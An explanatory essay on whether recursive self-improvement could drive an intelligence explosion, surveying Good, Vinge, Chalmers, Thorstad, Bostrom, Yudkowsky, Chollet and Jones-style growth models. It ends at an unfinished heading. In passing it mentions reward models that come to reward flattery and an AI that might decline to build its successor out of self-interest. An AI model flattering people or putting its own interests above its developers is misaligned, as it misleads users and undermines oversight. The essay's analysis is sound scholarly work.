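# Is a technological singularity driven by self-improving AI a plausible route to machines that exceed human abilities?

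## What do "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" mean?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), advances so fast that people can neither predict nor control the outcome. In the usual account, it would begin with a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help even more, until machines exceed human abilities. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions published between 1965 and 2026 and found that most terms were used only by the person who coined them. "Singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" are among the few that caught on, but writers use each of them loosely, with several meanings.

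The idea of the loop goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. People usually quote the version he published six years later in the article "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good thought it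 more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Philosophers still argue over whether the explosion follows from the premises.

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann remarked to a colleague, Stan Ulam, that accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word in a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, which Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as a "first in-print fling" at the subject. Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the word its lasting sense. Von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, but Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity. Vinge wrote that such intelligence might come from computers, large networks, close links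 between people and machines, or biology, and that once it drove progress, the models people use to think about the future would stop working. Vinge also wrote that it would be surprising if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

By 2007, "singularity" referred to at least three theories, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished in an essay that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The first is accelerating change, in which technological advances speed up further advances, so technology improves along smooth, usually exponential curves. Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is an example. The second is Vinge's idea of a horizon beyond which we can't predict the future. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, and by the same reasoning nobody can foresee what a mind much better than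 their own will do. The third is Good's runaway, in which each improvement in intelligence leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, just as a nuclear chain reaction grows when each fission triggers more than one other.

The strong forms of these theories conflict. If forecasters can use smooth curves to date the arrival of superhuman machines, and then extend those curves to 2099, there is no horizon. There is also no runaway, since a runaway would bend the curves. People still confuse the theories. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that "we are now in the singularity", but he also described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which sounds more like accelerating change than Good's intelligence explosion. Whether self-improving AI could produce machines that exceed human abilities is a question about the runaway.

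"Intelligence explosion" is Good's name for that runaway, and it too has a weaker and a stronger sense. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for AI capabilities that grow without limit before some fixed date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The weaker sense matters more here, because an explosion of that kind could transform the world and then level off.

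The origin of "recursive self-improvement" is unclear, but Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase and plausibly with inventing it. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, wrote of "recursive self-enhancement", and his 2007 chapter applied the now-standard phrase to "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. That description fits current practice badly. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reasonably asks what the "self" is. Today a company uses one model to help make the next, so the thing that improves itself is closer to a whole laboratory, including its staff and chips, than to a program.

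Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ in how much of the work the AI must do. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a strict definition in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. It states that "we are not there yet." Jack Clark, one of its two authors, has since called this the "maximalist" version and contrasted it with a "prosaic" one, in which AI makes the laboratories more productive and the gains compound. A broad definition covers both versions. It requires only that AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more in turn, whether or not people still take part.

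### How developers build a model

Current general-purpose AI rests on deep learning. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. The network gains its skills through these adjustments, so nobody writes them by hand. AI could, however, take over the work that people still do, which includes writing the training code, choosing the data, designing the network and deciding which experiments to run.

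Training begins with pretraining, in which the network reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to model training, notes that the result is a predictor and not yet an assistant. It may well follow a quiz question with another quiz question, because quiz questions tend to appear one after another in its training text.

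Post-training makes the predictor useful. Developers first show it examples of instructions properly followed. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two sources of reward. The first is human preference. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the main model is trained on the second model's ratings. However, the second model can end up rewarding flattery and padding. The other source is a check that a program can perform, such as whether the answer to a sum is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. A task whose result someone or something can check quickly and reliably is called a verifiable task. Rewards from such checks taught the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length without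 any data on human preferences, and the method is now the main way of building reasoning models and agents. Salvaggio credits it with much of the past year's improvement in coding and mathematics.

Developers make an agent by connecting the finished model to tools and letting it act over many steps. The agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. It can also hand parts of the job to other agents.

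AI can help at each of these stages. In pretraining, it can write and debug the training code or find a method that needs less computation. In post-training, it can invent practice tasks and write the programs that grade them. Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing code, maintaining infrastructure, supervising training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). AI took on the engineering first, and Anthropic still sees large gaps between Claude and skilled people in research judgement.

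### A fast loop and a slow one

Improvements made by AI can feed back into AI research through software or hardware, and the two routes differ greatly in speed. Software here means algorithms, data and code. Much of its progress shows up as higher algorithmic efficiency, meaning that developers need less computation to reach a given level of capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly two and a half each year.

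The generation time is how long it takes to get from an AI system to the better system it helps to build. Developers can use a new model to help build the next one almost immediately. A full training run for a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, but developers can also improve the same model repeatedly through further post-training. One cycle of the software loop can therefore take months, or weeks for smaller improvements.

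Hardware improves more slowly because it has to be manufactured. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* splits the hardware side into chip technology, where AI would help design better chips, and chip production, where AI would help make more of them. Production has the longest delays because it involves building new factories. Chan and colleagues describe manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

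This is why most of the recent debate concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, with the amount of computing hardware fixed. Such an explosion, if possible, could be over before the first new chip factory opened. Forethought argues that even if software alone can't produce an explosion, feedback loops involving hardware still might, though more slowly.

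### Compute, and how to measure capability

Researchers use "compute" to mean computing hardware and its use, and it has three purposes. Training compute produces the model. Experimental compute is for testing ideas, usually on smaller models, before an expensive full run. Inference compute runs finished models for customers or for the company's own research. In a laboratory staffed by AI, inference compute would determine the number of researchers, and experimental compute would determine how much equipment they had to share. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can run more AI researchers only by taking chips away from other uses.

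Judging whether progress is speeding up also requires a measure of progress, and two are in common use. One is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists the task sets used, which range from small computer operations to software engineering and machine-learning research. METR has each model attempt each task several times, fits a curve of success against human working time, and finds the point where success falls to 50%. The current version uses the original method with a larger set of tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

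METR (2026) explains that a five-hour horizon means a model has even odds of replacing five hours of human labour. People often take it to mean that the model can work alone for five hours, but the model usually needs far less time. The estimates are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even so, the growth is too large for such errors to obscure. Anthropic cites a horizon of about four minutes for its best model of March 2024 and twelve hours for a model two years later. A still newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached "at least" 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

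The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for general capability. Different models have taken different tests, so the index uses a technique from education for comparing pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI uses all the results at once to estimate a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark. A model's expected score depends on the gap *C* − *D*. It is about half marks when the two are equal and rises towards full marks as *C* pulls ahead. Because the index links hard new tests to easy old ones, it can still distinguish between models after they master any single test. The units are set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at a medium setting, at 150, so a gain of 20 points equals the difference between those two models.

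Both measures can include only problems that someone can put on a test and mark, and developers now train AI to solve this kind of problem. A rising score is therefore good evidence of progress on verifiable tasks but weaker evidence of progress on other tasks.

### Four claims that people run together

People discussing self-improving AI tend to confuse four claims: that AI helps with AI research, that AI could do all of it, that progress would then keep accelerating by itself, and that the result would exceed people at everything. Cunningham and colleagues open their paper with a table of definitions because people often conflate the ideas behind the first three.

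AI helps with AI research, but that alone proves little about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. The table defines a feedback loop as a system whose outputs today become inputs tomorrow, and most technologies have one by that definition. For example, engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips without causing an intelligence explosion.

Full automation is a much stronger claim. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" (R&D is research and development) as the point at which AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. They add that a company might reach this point and still keep its researchers because of regulation or slowness to change. The AI analyst Ajeya Cotra, whose terms Cunningham's collection includes, distinguishes three degrees of automation. She calls it "adequacy"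 when AIs can just barely keep a field going by themselves, "parity" when removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing all the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would speed it up. Two people who both predict "automated AI research" may mean milestones that are years apart without noticing.

Self-sustaining acceleration, in the same table, means that AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. If a laboratory doubles its algorithmic efficiency in twelve months, then doubles it again in nine with the same staff and chips, that is self-sustaining acceleration for as long as it lasts. It doesn't count if the second doubling came sooner only because the laboratory had bought three times as many chips. If every doubling takes twelve months, progress is exponential but not accelerating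 in this sense. Good inferred an explosion directly from machines that design machines. Cunningham and colleagues object that even complete automation need not lead to one, because new ideas may become harder to find or some scarce input may slow the loop down.

The last claim is that this process ends in "artificial superintelligence", which typically means a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Acceleration does not guarantee that. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, such as skill at optimising AI research benchmarks, from the "broad" ones that matter in the rest of the economy, and the narrow kind could improve quickly while the broad kind improves slowly. Chan and colleagues likewise think AI could become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it does so in general. A machine can also surpass people at a task without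 helping to design its successor, as Deep Blue did when it beat the world chess champion in 1997.

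## Does the argument from smarter designers to an explosion hold up?

Good's argument doesn't hold up as he stated it, because it needs an extra assumption about how much better each machine is at designing the next. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into separate premises so that sceptics would have to say which one they reject. His version doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious, because he measures intelligence by behaviour.

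### Three steps to superintelligence

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. People will create AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
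3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two. All three steps hold only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a war or a ban.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, deliberate engineers should be able to as well. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom weakened this second argument by pointing out that intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck. Since only intelligent beings can ask how likely it was to evolve, the fact that it evolved here doesn't show that it was likely. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, accepted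 that this raised enough doubt to leave emulation as the main argument.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulating a brain more accurately only gives you the same brain. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Developers now build AI this way, so the premise looks more plausible than it did in 2010.

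The third premise is Good's argument. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its maker AI₀, and let δ be the gap in intelligence between them. Suppose every machine in the line can create a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself. Then AI₂, AI₃ and so on eventually exceed any given level of intelligence. The mathematics is sound, but the supposition is doubtful. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design must also be 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design.

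### Better each time, but not without limit

Suppose the thesis fails. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Starting from an arbitrary score of 100, the two cases look like this:

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| 2 | 121.0 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 4 | 146.4 | 119.9 |
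| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | about 10,670 | 121.4 |

Every machine in the right-hand column is better than its maker, however long the series runs, but none reaches 122. So each machine could build a better one without the series ever getting more than about a fifth of the way to doubling.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott made this objection to Chalmers, who answered that his definitions rule out shrinking steps because δ is fixed. That is true, but it leaves open whether machines can keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers agreed that this is "the key issue" and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 published commentaries on his article focused on it.

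The steps don't have to stay that large forever, though. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an example, then steady gains of 10% get there in 49 generations, even if the gains shrink afterwards. Growth without limit can also be far too slow to matter. If the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the generation), the total eventually exceeds any bound, but a hundredfold increase takes around 60 billion billion generations. The argument therefore depends on how far the process gets in a reasonable number of generations, and how long each one takes.

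The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers admits that if it works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore offers a version that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It starts with a capacity G, such as programming ability, that people can build into machines at a level above their own. It assumes that more G brings proportionately more ability to create systems with G, and that enough extra G always brings some extra H, where H is a capacity people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If both assumptions hold, G explodes and H rises with it. I think this version is better for present-day AI, since developers can test programming ability directly, but it needs the extra assumption that other abilities improve along with programming.

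### What could break the chain

Structural obstacles, one of three kinds of possible failure Chalmers identifies, would mean that no capacity keeps amplifying itself. Human intelligence might already be near the maximum, people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish, as in the right-hand column. He replies that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop just short of the maximum. He takes diminishing returns more seriously, but adds that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion.

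With correlation obstacles, the explosion would still happen but would be uninteresting, because programs might keep getting better at programming without improving at science or diplomacy. Chalmers answers that a superb designer doesn't need those abilities itself if it can build other systems that have them.

Defeaters are reasons that machines able to build better successors might not do so. Some are situational, such as disasters or shortages of energy and money, and Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource. Others are motivational. Governments might forbid the work, or an AI+ might decide that creating its own replacement is not in its interests. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle to an explosion. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government would try to stop AI to prevent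 an explosion, they thought not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop it first.

### Do gains in intelligence carry over in full?

Chalmers has little direct evidence for proportionality. He points out that small differences in design ability between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

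In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad raises three objections to this example, all of which succeed. First, it comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that high returns would last through many rounds of improvement. Second, it confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Third, Turing's machines arguably couldn't design anything, so the example doesn't show design ability being passed on.

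A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences gave another reason for caution. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" who surpassed all existing teachers could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain limits what pupils can absorb. AI design may well be different, but the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish Good's conclusion.

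In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asks how large the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" are, meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains by using what it already has to improve itself. He returns to the comparison with a chain reaction, using figures from the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same ratio, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, too, the outcome depends both on whether each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement and on how long each round takes.

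Yudkowsky calls the case where each round falls short an "intelligence fizzle". An example would be a machine that needs exponentially more computation for each equal gain in performance, so that *w* units of thinking yield only log(*w*) units of improvement. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units yield about 6.908. If the machine adds that gain to its original 1,000 units, the new total of 1,006.908 yields about 6.915, an increase of only 0.007.

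Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle is human evolution. Natural selection is a slow, blind process. If intelligence got exponentially harder to improve, each advance should have taken much longer than the last, but the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It also didn't require an enormous brain, since ours is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky argues that if steady pressure from outside produced steady gains, a mind that applies its own growing intelligence to the same problem should improve faster and faster, provided it is good enough to get started.

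One objection is that selection may have focused increasingly on brains, so that more effort went into improving them in later periods than in earlier ones of the same length. Yudkowsky accepts that this probably happened, but says it can't have hidden a steep fall in returns. A mutation with a small reproductive advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population, so if each improvement had brought much less benefit than the last, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

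This is better evidence than the Turing example because it covers millions of years. It makes a limit just below human intelligence unlikely and doesn't suggest one just above. But it concerns brains and natural selection, and an engineer improving a neural network may face a quite different curve. Yudkowsky admits that the two curves could have different shapes, though he expects engineers to have the easier one.

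### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* puts the dispute into a formula:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort one more unit of intelligence requires. If optimisation power doubles while recalcitrance rises by half, improvement speeds up by a third. If both double, the rate doesn't change. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to Bostrom's book for an online reading group, he calls a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. He thought a slow transition unlikely.

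The formula can't support that forecast by itself. Nobody has a unit of intelligence or a way to measure recalcitrance in advance. You could only calculate recalcitrance afterward, by dividing the effort by the progress, and that would make the formula true whatever had happened. The predictions come from assumptions about how effort and recalcitrance change as the machine improves.

In one illustration, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence, which makes progress explosive. He motivates this by imagining that capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with the history of computer hardware and software. Thorstad replies that the effort behind better chips was far from constant, and that faster hardware doesn't bring an equal increase in intelligence. On his reading, recalcitrance rose over that history. MIRI's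 *Davis on AI capability and motivation* defends Bostrom on the grounds that he offered the equations "for illustration only" and knew that intelligence is not a single number. This defence is fair, but it also means the equations are no evidence for an explosion.

Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could tidy up the first brain emulation, give a machine the whole Library of Congress to read, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think they would keep working for long. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that a machine might cross a threshold in general reasoning and then improve itself rapidly. Thorstad says this merely restates the hope. The reading group's guide, *Superintelligence 6*, similarly calls the case for a faster transition "weak", because the gains from spare hardware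 and unread text are one-off. It concludes that the argument has to rest on a huge increase in optimisation power. That increase is supposed to come from the machine improving itself, so the argument again depends on the proportionality thesis.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad claims that people who argue that an explosion will happen need very good evidence and haven't produced it. He gives five reasons for doubt, but he doesn't claim that an explosion is impossible.

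He first objects that the hypothesis requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, while rapid growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

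But how extraordinary an explosion seems depends on what you compare it with. Yudkowsky complains that everyone who reasons from past cases picks a different set. The economist Robin Hanson compares the coming of AI with the arrival of farming and industry, and expects the economy's doubling time to fall to between a week and a month. Kurzweil uses the history of computer chips. One online sceptic uses past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. Yudkowsky adds that human brains of essentially constant design produced all the technological trends, so there is no reason for those trends to stay the same once the researchers improve. This undermines confident dismissal of an explosion, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence for one. Thorstad's demand also has much less force against the weaker kind of explosion, which can level off.

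Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy ones are caught first, which leaves the harder ones. He argues that AI researchers won't escape this, because the difficulty comes from the problems that remain and not from who works on them. He is right that they can't abolish it, but if each discovery makes them better researchers, they may still make discoveries faster and faster, depending on whether their skill grows more quickly than the difficulty. Yudkowsky makes essentially this point about computer chips. Rising difficulty therefore doesn't refute the argument for an explosion unless someone shows that it rises faster than skill.

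Another objection is that bottlenecks could limit the speedup. If ten parts of a program take equal time and nine of them become instantaneous, the program runs only ten times faster. Thorstad infers that a single step that is hard to speed up could hold up the whole process of self-improvement. That is possible, but a tenfold speedup would still turn a decade of progress into a year. Yudkowsky replies that intelligent systems look for ways round an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks don't try to push a control rod back out of the reactor. This reply works where there is a way round, but intelligence may not help much with an experiment that takes six months to run.

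Thorstad also points to physical limits. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These limits are real, but they would stop machines from exceeding human abilities only if they were close to the human level. Yudkowsky notes that signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, which suggests a lot of room to improve on the brain. A software-driven explosion also wouldn't need smaller transistors.

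Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

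Computing power isn't the only input, though. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, which had a chess rating of around 2,700 on hardware that performed 11.8 billion operations a second, with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. Better algorithms had more than made up for having a fifth of the computing power. Whether progress is linear also depends partly on the scale. In chess ratings, a given gap in points always means the same odds of winning, so steady gains in points are exponential gains in the odds of beating a given opponent. Thorstad's argument therefore has the same problem with rescaled measures of intelligence as Chalmers's.

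### Can intelligence grow apart from its surroundings?

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, rejects the view of intelligence behind the explosion argument. He published an essay in November 2017 called "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", though his website now lists it as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". Crivello quotes him in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* as saying that the brain is "one piece in a broader system" that includes the body, other people and culture, and that the environment currently limits human intelligence. On this view, a better brain alone would achieve little. Chollet cites feral children, who grow up without human culture and never acquire language. He also asks how a human brain would cope in the body of an octopus.

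His most sweeping claim is that general intelligence doesn't exist. He bases it on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote, answers that the real world is not a random sample of all possible problems. Suppose you have to predict a coin that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is excellent for one particular coin. A more general rule, due to Laplace, estimates the chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails as

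$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 5/6. Given a couple of hundred tosses, it predicts a coin that lands heads 73% of the time almost as well as the special rule for that coin, and it also adapts to a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still, and will notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule misses. The theorem that no method works in every conceivable world therefore leaves room for machines that are more general than people, because some methods work in far more of the situations that actually arise.

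Culture raises a harder problem. Chalmers had already answered a similar objection from other critics. If intelligence requires a body and a culture, he argued, engineers can give AI systems robotic bodies and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings as well as the brain. MIRI adds the example of AlphaGo Zero. People learn Go from centuries of accumulated games and from stronger players, but this program reached a far superhuman level in three days by playing against itself, without learning from any human games. Yudkowsky remarks that humanity also had to build up its knowledge without a teacher.

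The Go example supports his argument less than he wants, because Go has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games on a computer. To find out whether a new training method works, an AI has to run the experiment. However, Chollet's objection concerns a lone "brain in jar", whereas today a whole laboratory improves itself, drawing on a large share of civilisation's writings. The part of the objection that still applies is that the AI's surroundings may not improve as quickly as the AI.

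Chollet expects intelligence to go on advancing at a linear pace, as science does, according to Mind Matters (2018). *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, which is sympathetic to Chollet, summarizes his argument as the claim that exponential growth may run into exponential bottlenecks. Yudkowsky partly agrees about science. He suspects that in many fields exponentially greater investment yields roughly constant progress, but he attributes this to additional researchers diluting the average contribution, which might not apply to AI.

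### What argument can't settle

The ability to build a better machine doesn't guarantee an explosion, and neither diminishing returns nor the no-free-lunch theorem rules one out. The size of the returns is an empirical question. To test the proportionality thesis, researchers would have to measure how much a better model speeds up development of the next one when staff and chips stay the same, and how much harder each further improvement has become. They would also have to check whether progress in programming brings progress in other fields, and how long each round of improvement takes.

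Yudkowsky proposed something like this in 2013, with each side writing down the growth curves it believes in, discarding those that history contradicts, and seeing what the rest predict. Even then he expected only a few yes-or-no answers, not a precise forecast. Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example also applies to any measurement researchers can make today. High returns now would be evidence that an explosion could start, but much weaker evidence about how far it could go.

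## When does the feedback loop speed up, and when does it fade?

Each improvement in AI makes AI researchers more productive, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find. Many recent models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation for weighing these two effects, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The equation can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

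### Jones's law

Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research effort going into it. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, the law is

$$\text{rate of improvement} = A^{1-\beta} \times E^{\lambda}$$

The rate of improvement is how much *A* rises per month. A gain of 10 points matters more to software that scores 20 than to software that scores 1,000, so it helps to divide both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate as a proportion:

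$$\text{growth rate} = \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

Effort pushes progress along from the top of the fraction, and rising difficulty holds it back from the bottom.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of constant size would improve software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate, so the same team needs twice as long for each doubling as for the one before. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls this the "fishing-out" effect, the same idea as Thorstad's pond. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives examples from AI. Developers got easy gains from removing duplicated text from their training data and from correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data, but they can make each discovery only once.

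The exponent λ measures how much a laboratory gains from adding researchers who work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number makes progress only 74% faster, because some researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect less of this duplication among AI systems than among people, because copies of the same system should be easier to coordinate.

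The two exponents combine into a single number. Suppose progress is steady, so the fraction above isn't changing. Each doubling of effort multiplies the top by 2^λ, and each doubling of *A* multiplies the bottom by 2^β. For the bottom to keep up, *A* has to double λ/β times whenever effort doubles. This ratio is called the returns to research effort:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, for example, software doubles twice for every doubling of effort. Eth and Davidson define *r* using cumulative effort, meaning all the work anyone has put into the field, because a company that doubles its staff overnight doesn't double the quality of its software overnight. When effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort doubles just as often, so the two definitions agree. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from the record of human research, before AI takes over the work. Published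 estimates fall on both sides of 1.

### Letting AI do the research

As long as people do the research, *E* grows only when somebody hires more of them. If AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, Chan and colleagues assume that effort grows in proportion to software quality, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. This is straightforward if better software reduces the compute each AI researcher needs, since doubling *A* then lets the same chips run twice as many. It is less obvious if the better software goes into training a more capable model. The number of AI researchers may then stay the same, so the assumption requires each one to contribute twice as much effort.

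Putting *kA* in place of *E* gives

$$\text{growth rate} = \frac{(kA)^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}} = k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Since *k*^λ is constant, the growth rate now depends only on *A*. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If they are equal, every doubling takes the same time. If λ is smaller, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Dividing λ > β by β turns the condition for acceleration into *r* > 1.

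The threshold for *r* is 1 for much the same reason as in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor example. One doubling of research effort leads to *r* doublings of software, and because the software does the research, research effort then doubles *r* times for the next round.

*r* is unlikely to be exactly 1 by chance, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people could hold progress near a steady pace by adding barriers when it looks too fast and removing them when it looks too slow. Lockdowns had a similar effect on Covid, whose reproduction number stayed around 1 for long periods in many countries.

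Ord instead uses *r* for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of *A* in the rate of improvement once AI does the research. His *r* also has its threshold at 1, but it equals λ/β only when β is 1 or when both quantities are 1.

### Two worked cases

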